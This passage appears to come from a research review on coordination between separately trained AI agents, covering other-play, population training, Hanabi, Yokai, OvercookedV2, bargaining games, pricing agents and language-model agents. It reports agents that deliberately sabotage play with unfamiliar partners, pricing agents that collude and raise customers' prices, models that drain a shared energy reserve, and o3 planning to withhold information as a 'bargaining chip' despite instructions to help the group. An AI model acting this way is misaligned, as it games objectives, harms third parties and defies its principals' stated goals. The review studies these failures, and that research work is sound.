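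In the climbing game, a large enough bonus would keep both agents on the safe action *c*, which scores 5. The best outcome scores 11 and no other outcome matches it, so the agents would lose more than half their reward to avoid a clash that wasn't a risk.

### What developers must agree on

Each of these methods assumes that the other developer uses it too, and each also needs some further agreement.

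| Method | What the developers must share or know |
|---|---|
| Other-play | The task's symmetries |
| Off-belief learning | The reference policy, the number of levels and a simulator that can start from any position |
| Learned return symmetries | How to search for relabelings, and starting policies varied enough to reveal them |
| Strong entropy regularization | A similar and sufficiently large entropy bonus, for a network of a similar kind |

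Hu and colleagues argued that if both developers use other-play, neither can do better by switching to another method. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that developers who both use other-play may still train incompatible agents, because several incompatible policies can tie for the highest other-play score and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

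The two-round lever game shows how such ties arise. The agents earn 1 point each time they pull the same lever, and each sees the other's first pull before making its second. With three levers, the best other-play policy begins with a random pull. If the agents match, both repeat their choice; otherwise, both switch to the one lever neither pulled. They match in the first round a third of the time and in the second round every time, for an average score of 4/3.

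With two levers, a miss leaves no unused lever to meet at. The agents also have to coordinate after a match, because they could both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever, and either plan works. Renaming the levers doesn't change whether an agent repeats or switches, so other-play gives both plans the same score. An agent from a run that learned to repeat will therefore miss a partner from a run that learned to switch.

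Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule to other-play and proved that the result was optimal under their formal definition of the problem. But they considered the solution unsatisfying. A tie-breaking rule is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such conventions.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether small differences in code could also undermine an agreement. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the type of neural network, the discount factor and the initial weights. They trained eight agents with each version to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, and discarded the 11 versions with self-play scores below 5. Among the remaining versions, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions.

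That is reassuring about programming details, but it is weaker evidence about two companies that read the same specification differently, because a single team wrote all the versions and used the same definition of other-play in each.

All this work also treats the task as common knowledge, meaning that all developers know it exactly, know that the others know it, and so on. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that for trained agents this amounts to having identical simulators. Their example is a group of rescue robots that come from several manufacturers and meet after an earthquake. The robots have different sensors and learned in somewhat different disaster simulations.

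Other-play can make agents fail to coordinate when one of their simulators has an error. Suppose one company's simulator shows the third lever as the odd one in the lever game, and the other company's shows the eighth. Each agent pulls the lever that stands out in its own simulator, so the two never choose the same lever.

In Anwar and colleagues' version of the problem, a true task is drawn from a known range, and each agent receives its own distorted copy. The agents then act in the true task. Each agent treats its copy as private information and allows for the possibility that its partner saw a different one. This turns the problem back into an ordinary coordination problem, so existing methods apply. The developers no longer need identical simulators, but they must all know the range of possible tasks and how each agent's copy is likely to be wrong.

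### Training with many partners

The second approach doesn't require the new partner's developer to have agreed to anything. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple version called fictitious co-play:

1. Train many pairs of agents in self-play, each from a different seed.
2. Save a copy of each agent at an early stage of training, partway through and at the end.
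3. Freeze all the copies.
4. Train a new agent, giving it a partner from this collection at random in each game. Only the new agent learns.

The fully trained partners are all skilled, but they have different conventions. Copies saved early in training wander, hesitate and make mistakes, so they stand in for beginners. They also create the messy situations in which some Overcooked agents ended up standing in a corner. The partners need to stay frozen because, if they kept learning, they would adapt to the new agent and the whole group could end up with one shared convention.

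In Overcooked, people scored higher with fictitious co-play agents than with self-play agents, and strongly preferred the former. Fictitious co-play agents also outperformed agents trained with an imitation of human play, even though fictitious co-play used no human data. Removing the early copies of the training partners made the agents worse at working with new partners.

Different seeds don't guarantee different partners, as the near-identical Rainbow agents in Hanabi showed. Maximum entropy population training, which Anwar and colleagues also adapted to their noisy tasks, therefore pays partners to differ. While the $n$ partners are in training, each receives the modified reward

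$$R(s,u) - \alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(u \mid s)\right)$$

The sum divided by $n$ is the average probability that the population takes action $u$ in state $s$. An action with an average probability of 0.9 earns a bonus of about 0.11$\alpha$, and one with 0.1 earns 2.30$\alpha$. The final agent then practices most with the partners it finds hardest to work with. But the bonus may not produce new conventions, because it also rewards rare actions that serve no purpose, such as a cook's detour to the onions.

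Other methods search for new conventions directly, by training each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the collection. An agent can exploit this objective by learning to recognize when its partner is not a copy of itself and then playing badly on purpose, which lowers the cross-play score without producing a useful new convention.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) discourages agents from sabotaging the game whenever a position looks unfamiliar. It starts some practice games from positions that arose partly in play with a stranger, then has the agent finish with its own partner and score as well as it can, so sabotage loses reward. In Overcooked, an agent trained with partners produced this way adapted to people's conventions and scored above human level when playing with people.

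Any collection of separately trained partners leaves out styles of play that fall between theirs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a neural network to encode a player's behavior as a short list of numbers and to reproduce the behavior from that list. Choosing new numbers creates a partner that was never in the collection, perhaps with one player's route and another's timing. In tests with people in Overcooked, training with these generated partners improved scores whether the network had learned from simulated agents, from people or from both.

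Researchers have also tried to get similar benefits from training with one partner. After normal training, Yu and colleagues replaced 20% of the partner's actions with random ones. This raised the average cross-play score of their SAD agents only from 14.12 to 14.70, but raised their score with agents from other learning methods from 11.32 to 13.19. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* describes varying the task instead, by training an agent and a single partner in a large range of generated kitchens rather than one.

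The results with people are the best evidence for this approach, since the researchers did not choose the partners' strategies. But nearly all of these results come from the original Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues later attributed most failures between strangers in that game to unfamiliar situations. Training with partners that make mistakes prepares an agent for such situations. The gains in Overcooked may therefore be weak evidence that the approach helps in tasks where partners use conflicting codes.

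In the lever game, training with a collection of self-play partners gives an agent no reason to choose the odd lever, because none of those partners pulls it. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their failed attempt to use a population in Hanabi.

### Yokai

By 2025, several methods had nearly solved Hanabi when the unfamiliar partner came from another run of the same method. This left little room to measure progress, so Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) proposed a new test in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. In Yōkai, players take turns looking at face-down cards and moving them, trying to group them by color. They can leave hints but cannot talk, and each player must track what the other knows as the cards move.

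*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reproduces the scores from the nine-card version that spares agents the need to remember the cards they have seen.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Independent PPO with a large entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Off-belief learning lost very little in cross-play in Hanabi, but in Yokai it scored lowest in self-play and lost more than a third of that score with strangers. Strong entropy regularization did better but left a large gap between self-play and cross-play. In their own Yokai experiments, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only with an entropy bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play. Success in Hanabi was therefore a poor predictor of success in Yokai, even though both games require players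 to work out what a partner knows.

When agents had to remember the cards, those trained with other-play scored 0.0 even in self-play, so they had failed to learn the game at all. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games of this version.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked so that broad experience would no longer be enough to work well with a new partner. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only nearby squares, and there are several recipes. A sign shows which dish to make, but in the new layouts only one cook can see it. That cook must find a way to tell the other, and serving the wrong dish can lower the score.

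The three kinds of layout differ in how the cooks can share the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that displays it. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Demo Cook has no button or delivery feedback, so a cook has to show the recipe by starting to make it. The table gives average self-play and cross-play scores for ten runs of each method. "Varied starts" refers to training from saved positions, which had removed much of the loss in the original game.

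| Layout | Self-play training | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
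| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In the simple Grounded Coordination layout, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners but −55 with partners from other training runs. They had learned to avoid the penalty for pressing the button by signaling in other ways, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners misread these signals and either kept delivering the wrong dish or stopped working.

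Other-play and fictitious co-play usually did better than ordinary self-play, but no method came close to the scores that self-play agents earn with familiar partners. Fictitious co-play had the smallest gaps between scores with copies and scores with new partners, partly because its agents cooked poorly even with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small collection of partners and suggest that a larger one might help. They expected agents trained with off-belief learning to discover the button but did not test this.

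Muglich and colleagues tried learned return symmetries in the same simple layout. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 for ordinary self-play agents to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, ordinary self-play agents averaged −55 in cross-play. Pairs in this layout tend to work either very well or very badly, so an average over five runs depends heavily on which conventions the agents happened to learn.

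### When the convention has to form during play

The Test-Time Protocol layouts are hardest for fixed strategies because no signal has an agreed meaning at the start. Suppose there are two recipes and two signals, and a correct dish earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. If each agent arrives with a fixed code, half of all pairs will have matching codes and get every dish right, while the rest will have opposite codes and get every dish wrong. The average score is 0, and better cooking skills won't improve it.

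If the cook reverses its reading of the signals after a wrong delivery while its partner keeps signaling as before, pairs with matching codes still earn 10. Pairs with opposite codes lose 1 point on the first dish and earn 9 on the rest, for a total of 8, so the average is 9. But if the partner also reverses its code after a wrong dish, the two remain mismatched, like the copying agents in the repeated lever game, and the average goes back to 0.

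A frozen policy can include compatible rules for adapting, as the best policy for the game with three levers and two rounds does. Other-play favors that policy, and in principle it also rewards an agent that assigns meaning to a signal after seeing whether a delivery succeeded. But such rules are much harder to learn in a kitchen than in the lever game, because a signal is useless until the partner has learned to use it, and the reward may come many moves later. There may also be several equally good ways to decide who adapts, which creates the same kind of tie that Treutlein and colleagues identified.

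In fictitious co-play, the agent trains with partners that use different codes, so it could learn to test a partner's code and adjust to it. But those partners come from self-play, where each already shares a code with its own copies, so none of them needs to adjust to anyone. The agent therefore gets no practice at settling a convention with a partner that is also trying to settle one.

Researchers have begun to study this step separately. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) introduces a game in which two agents must privately choose the same card out of five. Each sees the cards in a different arrangement, so "the red one" and "the one on the left" are useless as conventions. Before choosing, the agents must settle on a card by pointing at cards. Coding agents, which are language models that write a policy as a computer program, have since far outscored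 the trained agents on OvercookedV2, including the layouts where agents must form conventions during play.

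## Separately trained agents with conflicting interests, from 2021

The players in Hanabi and the cooks in Overcooked share one score, so an agent that works out what its partner is doing has good reason to go along with it. Agents that act for different people have less reason to do so. Suppose two companies each train software to negotiate a contract. Both would gain from a deal, but one possible deal favors the first company and another favors the second. Even if each agent reached good deals with every partner it trained with, the two may fail to agree because they insist on different terms.

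*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes bargaining problems, which combine miscoordination with conflict. A bargaining problem has several equilibria that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, and the parties disagree about which is best. The agents need a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and separate developers may choose different rules.

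### Two fair rules and no agreement

The smallest example is a game in which two agents each choose *B* or *S*. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays *B* | Agent 2 plays *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *B* | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays *S* | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents want to match each other's choice. A utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the largest total payoff, *B* (5 against 4). An egalitarian rule picks the outcome with the highest payoff for the worse-off agent, *S* (2 against 1). Both rules are impartial because neither depends on which agent is which.

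When agent 1 comes from a utilitarian training run and agent 2 from an egalitarian one, agent 1 plays *B*, agent 2 plays *S*, and both get 0, although both would have got more than 0 if they had chosen the same action. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't require greed, because if agent 1 is the egalitarian and agent 2 the utilitarian, each chooses the outcome that is better for the other, and both still get 0.

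A third well-known rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the product of the two payoffs. Both agreements have a product of 4. If the agents instead choose between *B* and *S* with a coin toss they can both see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. This rule therefore selects the coin toss, and the three rules all give different answers.

Impartiality alone can settle some cases. If the two agreements had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule, since it gives each agent 2.5 on average. Impartiality also excludes some lopsided outcomes. For example, no impartial rule would select (1, 11) over (15, 10), even though agent 2 prefers it. But impartiality is not enough when the game is asymmetric and more than one outcome is defensible.

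The remedies for miscoordination don't help much here. Other-play can't relabel *B* and *S* because they have different payoffs. Copying the partner's last choice still produces a match, but if agent 2 copies a stubborn agent 1, it earns 1 per round. Agent 2 would earn 2 if agent 1 did the copying, so its developer would prefer that. Even an announcement such as "I will play *B*" is partly a bargaining move. Training with many partners could teach an agent to give way to stubborn ones, which would give other developers a reason to build stubborn agents.

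### When a different idea of fairness looks like cheating

To test this with trained agents, Stastny and colleagues adapted a method based on tit-for-tat. Each agent learns one policy that maximizes a chosen measure of group welfare and another that punishes its partner. It follows the cooperative policy until it detects cheating, then punishes for a while.

In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. They did worse in a game where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The two must pick up a "cooperation coin" together, and always doing so gives the largest total reward, but one agent benefits more. A rule that penalizes inequality would let the other agent sometimes take a "disagreement coin" for itself.

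In the results table, 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means a complete breakdown. A flexible agent can follow either rule.

| | Role 2: utilitarian | Role 2: inequality-averse | Role 2: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1: utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Role 1: inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Role 1: flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

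Agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, so their average cross-play score of 0.52 is not typical of either. Stastny and colleagues found that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it. That could explain the gap between the two scores, if conflict starts only when the agent that benefits less takes an extra coin and its utilitarian partner objects.

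A flexible agent has a list of acceptable rules and first checks whether its partner is following a different rule from that list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the rules. In the *B* and *S* game, two flexible agents that start out mismatched both choose again at random, which gives them an even chance of matching in the next round and keeps them from swapping choices forever. The agents failed to agree only when their lists had no rule in common.

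But flexibility can be exploited, because an agent that accepts both rules will end up following the inequality-averse rule if its partner accepts nothing else. The payoff table shows why developers cannot avoid this by training better. Suppose an egalitarian agent 2 is in equilibrium with its training partner, which earns 2 per round. That partner is already playing its best reply, so no other agent 1 can earn more than 2 against the same policy. By the same argument, agent 2 cannot earn more than 1 against a utilitarian agent 1 that is in equilibrium with its own partner. When these two agents meet, they can get at most 2 and 1, which is less in total than either agreement. To do better, at least one of them must be able to accept the other's rule, and a partner that accepts only its own rule can exploit that.

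These experiments also made agreement easier than it might be in practice. The agents had exact information about each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules. Companies that use agents to negotiate with each other might have reason to hide what a deal is worth to them.

### Pricing agents that lose their high prices

Two sellers in the same market also have conflicting interests. Each wants the other's customers, but both profit if neither cuts its price. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) asked whether pricing agents that learn to keep prices high with one rival can do so with another.

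The researchers simulated two sellers that repeatedly set prices at the same time, each choosing from 20 possible prices. A seller's profit is its price minus its cost, times the quantity sold. Some customers switch when the other seller is cheaper. Each seller used Q-learning and saw both prices from the previous round. Training continued until neither seller's choices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took more than two million rounds on average. The researchers trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels.

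They measured collusion with the index

$$M = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^C - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ is their profit at the competitive equilibrium of a single round, and $\pi^C$ is the most they could earn by setting prices jointly. The index is 0 for ordinary competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

With their training partners, the agents averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 on the index, depending on the cost level. Eschenbaum and colleagues then froze the policies and paired agents from runs that differed only in their random seeds. Profits fell to about the competitive level and did not recover when the frozen agents played for longer. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average.

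The agents had overfitted to their rivals. Each policy lists a price for each of the 400 combinations of the two previous prices, but a pair encounters only a few of them once its prices have settled. Two pairs can therefore settle on the same high price while reacting differently to other prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined agents from two such pairs and started them from random prices, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the high price that both agents had charged in training.

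The exception came when each agent could see only its own last price. At the higher cost levels, these agents learned to keep prices high and did almost equally well with a new rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that a smaller set of possible strategies leaves less room for overfitting. A simpler reason to expect this result is that a frozen agent unable to see its rival's price will charge the same sequence of prices against any rival, if it starts from the same price. Such an agent also cannot respond if a smarter rival undercuts it.

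Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the swap with 1,024 trained pairs and 15 prices. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell 80%, from 0.669 among training partners to 0.134 across 2,000 random pairings. Agents from different pairs that had settled on the same price scored about the same with each other (0.138). To reach that high price, the agents needed matching reactions to every price that might come up on the way, not just agreement on the final price.

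### Who is harmed when sellers fail to coordinate

For the sellers, this is the same kind of failure as a low score in Hanabi, but it benefits their customers. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's market, a unit costs 1 to make, competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and a perfect cartel would charge about 1.93. Swapping the sellers' partners lowered the index from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in the average price from about 1.78 to about 1.53, or about 14%.

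Raising a low cross-play score may not be desirable, since any method that helps separately trained agents coordinate might also help sellers keep prices high. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that two sellers struggled to both reach high profits when one explored for longer than the other, because the slower learner could exploit a rival that had already settled. They then trained a newcomer on records of an established seller's behavior. When the newcomer's reward also included the rival's success, the two quickly reached high prices.

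Researchers disagree about what the original pairs had learned. In an influential 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment that deters undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern but found that forcing an agent to *raise* its price usually set off the same response. They also tested the agents against a program that kept its price high until an agent undercut it and charged the competitive price from then on. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut the program.

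A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, so the rivals' reactions deterred the simplest kind of cheating. But an agent that planned its best response to its partner's fixed policy could have earned 17.5% more on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the agents had stopped exploring and never tried the better strategy. If so, the high price was specific to the two agents that had trained together, which would explain why neither could maintain it with a new partner.

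The benefit to customers may not last if the agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues paired the sellers with new partners and let them keep learning, the sellers' gain over competitive profits fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return, but thought it would take too long in a real market.

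Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found a faster recovery. They let each seller choose a kind of pretrained policy and a learning rate, and looked for combinations that neither seller would want to change. When both sellers had a cost of 1, sellers using these combinations reached about 50% to 70% of the possible gain from collusion within 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if they reprice every 15 minutes. Collusion didn't persist when one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain from competing. It was also weaker when the sellers began with pessimistic estimates of future profit.

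Language models that set prices for competing sellers can keep those prices high without having trained together. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. Two copies told to pursue long-term profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The table shows how prices changed when the sellers differed.

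| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient, same model | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Language model and a frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 21% |

The larger version set a high price and the smaller one followed, so differences between agents can also help them coordinate by giving them roles. Whether separately built agents compete therefore depends on how they differ. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage a variety of algorithms, but the 21% result is a reason not to rely on variety alone.

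Most of the other evidence comes from Q-learning in small simulated markets. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. Simple online repricing programs may behave quite differently.

### An energy reserve that agents drain

Conflict over a shared resource harms the agents themselves. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four language-model agents in charge of households that produce and use electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if it stores its whole surplus in a private battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four together need 11 kWh per round from a shared reserve.

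The reserve refills a little each day, like a fish population. With $S$ kWh in a reserve that can hold $K$, the amount it gains is

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the renewal rate. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest when it is half full, at $rK/4$. Here $K$ starts at 60 kWh and the reserve starts half full, at 30. Draining the reserve too far also damages it, which lowers $K$.

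Each agent was instructed to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. It knew that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply, but it had no instruction to protect the reserve or cooperate. It could reduce its own demand or contribute some of its daytime surplus, but it could not communicate with the others or see what they had taken. If the reserve ran short, each agent received the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the grid, though it was instructed to limit these purchases.

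The researchers changed only the renewal rate. They ran each condition ten times for each of three models. Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of the same model. The "reserve gap" in the table is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. Rounds that end at or above that level count as zero.

| Condition | Largest possible renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
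|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Demand equals renewal | 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Greater scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Under the greatest scarcity, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve or came within half a kilowatt-hour of doing so. Households then had to buy more from the grid. For Grok, average purchases per run rose from 0.5 kWh when demand equaled renewal to 28.4 kWh. Asking the models to reason longer greatly reduced the gap for Gemini, to 0.102, but didn't help the other two.

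A simplified calculation for the greatest scarcity shows how the reserve collapses. It assumes that every household takes its full 2.75 kWh each night, nobody contributes, and the reserve is undamaged. The renewal rate is 0.611.

| Round | Reserve at start | Renewal | Taken | Reserve at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 19.7 |
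| 8 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

(Figures are rounded.) The reserve loses less than 2 kWh in the first round, but a smaller reserve renews more slowly, so the losses grow. After round 10 it is empty and cannot refill by itself. Each household has received 25.5 kWh by then. If all four had taken 2.29 kWh per round instead, the reserve would have stayed at 30 kWh, and each would have received 55 kWh over 24 rounds.

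One household can't achieve this alone. If it takes 2.29 kWh while the others still take 2.75, the reserve lasts until round 12. The careful household again gets about 25.5 kWh in total, while its restraint raises the total for each of the others to about 30.5.

Even so, self-interest didn't make the collapse inevitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested households would act if they planned ahead using a limited set of simple strategies. When the households valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's, they preserved the reserve in every condition. At 90%, they drained it under scarcity. The language models' results resembled those of the less patient households, but this doesn't explain why the models took too much, since poor planning or misunderstanding the renewal rule could produce the same pattern.

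### Separate training or incentives?

Separate training cannot explain the result of the energy experiment, because every agent in a run was a copy of the same model. Scarcity changed the agents' behavior while the model and its instructions stayed the same. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also changed agents' behavior without changing their training. In one game, two copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares but a payoff of 0.9. Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the high bids, while agents told to think about ten rounds, and shown how low bids could help everyone, learned to cooperate. Because the prompt explained the benefit, the result shows that the agents could cooperate, but not that they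 would have discovered the idea themselves.

Incentives don't fully determine the outcome. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people usually finished a shared-resource game with some of the resource left, while groups of language models tended to exhaust it.

To test whether separate training makes the failure worse, researchers would need to keep the reserve, instructions and demand the same and change only which agents share the reserve. They could compare four copies of one model, four different models, and four agents trained together on this task. The third group is needed because copies share a policy but may never have practiced together. If all three groups drained the reserve equally fast, incentives would be enough to explain the failure. If only the four different models drained it, unfamiliar partners would be the more likely cause.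 Researchers could then repeat the comparison with instructions to maximize the whole group's supply, to measure how much of the failure remains without the conflict.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) comes closest to this comparison. It compares a team of five different models sharing an orchard with teams made up of five copies of each model. The mixed team used up the orchard about as quickly as four of the single-model teams, and far sooner than the team of Claude Opus 5.5 copies. One careful agent could not make up for four that took too much, just as one household could not save the energy reserve.

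In a different game, which required cleaning that benefited everyone, the mixed team kept cleaning and collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. The models that cleaned least gained the most from being in a mixed team. Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had with its own copies, so a team can do well overall while one member does much worse.

Four of the five models also depleted the orchard quickly when playing with their own copies, so the orchard result doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused any harm. A better test would combine different models that each preserve the orchard when playing with copies of themselves. If that team still depleted it, the agents' incentives and individual habits alone could not explain the failure.

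## Language-model agents paired with unfamiliar partners

The agents that failed with strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked had each learned a single game from scratch. Language models are trained on text about games, teamwork and social customs, and two of them can often discuss a problem before acting. If one numbers the cells of a map by row and the other by column, they could resolve the difference in that discussion. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a generally capable agent would avoid such failures, and that these failures would become rarer as models improve.

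Many of the relevant experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, and fewer pair different models. Copies have the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), but each sees only its own part of the task. Their scores measure how well a model works with a copy of itself, not how well it works with an unfamiliar partner.

### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, November 2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes whose shortest routes took about seven to nine steps. Two agents each received a text map with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents exchanged messages for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. Nobody told them how to describe a position. Afterwards, another model extracted the agreed route, and a program checked it under many coordinate systems so that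 the pair would not lose points for unusual notation.

If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the pair's last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, the score is $(a-b)/a$. A pair that ends two steps from the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The second condition matters because merging two maps takes some work in itself. About a third of the models did markedly worse with half-maps, but most could still solve the mazes at least partly. When each model worked with a copy of itself, nearly all the scores dropped. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tended to lose the most.

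In one failure, two copies of Grok-3 used different coordinate conventions. The first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the opening messages didn't reveal the mismatch. The first agent had also described a cell it couldn't see as open, so the mismatch wasn't the only mistake. Still, the episode shows that copies of one model don't necessarily use the same convention in a conversation.

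Davidson and colleagues also paired some different models, and which model spoke first made a large difference. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the opening message the researchers examined, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened less carefully, o3 partly copied its style.

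In another test, o3 sent only the opening message, and a second copy of the weak model then took its place. That message substantially raised the weak models' scores. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had talked for several turns helped less. Announcing a convention at the start is therefore an easy remedy, provided that one of the agents does it.

Most mixed pairs did no better than the stronger model did with its own copy, but that could reflect the weaker partner's limits rather than unfamiliarity. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini provide stronger evidence that unfamiliarity matters, because each did better with its own copy than with the other. Pairs of copies also had about 40% lower odds of disagreeing.

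### Joint work without hard reasoning

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed most of the reasoning that a maze still requires. They gave ten copies of one model 100 pieces of information to share. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request pieces without penalty, and they lost nothing by sending one because they kept their own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximize the whole group's revenue.

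The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. Agents can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in a 20-round game. A simple program that followed this strategy finished 204.

| Model | Share of the program's output | When a program made all requests | When a program answered all requests |
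|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The last column shows that o3 could ask for information and submit tasks almost perfectly, but failed when it had to send information to others. In its private notes, o3 planned to withhold pieces of information and called one "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared nearly tripled its output.

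Yadav and colleagues conclude that some capable models withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping, but the result for o3-mini complicates this. o3-mini responded to about 95% of requests when the agents made their own, but its output collapsed when a program made the requests instead. The program asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the number of requests may have contributed to the collapse, along with any reluctance to share.

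General ability correlated only weakly with output across the eight models tested (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. All ten agents in each game were copies of the same model, so unfamiliar partners can't have caused the failure.

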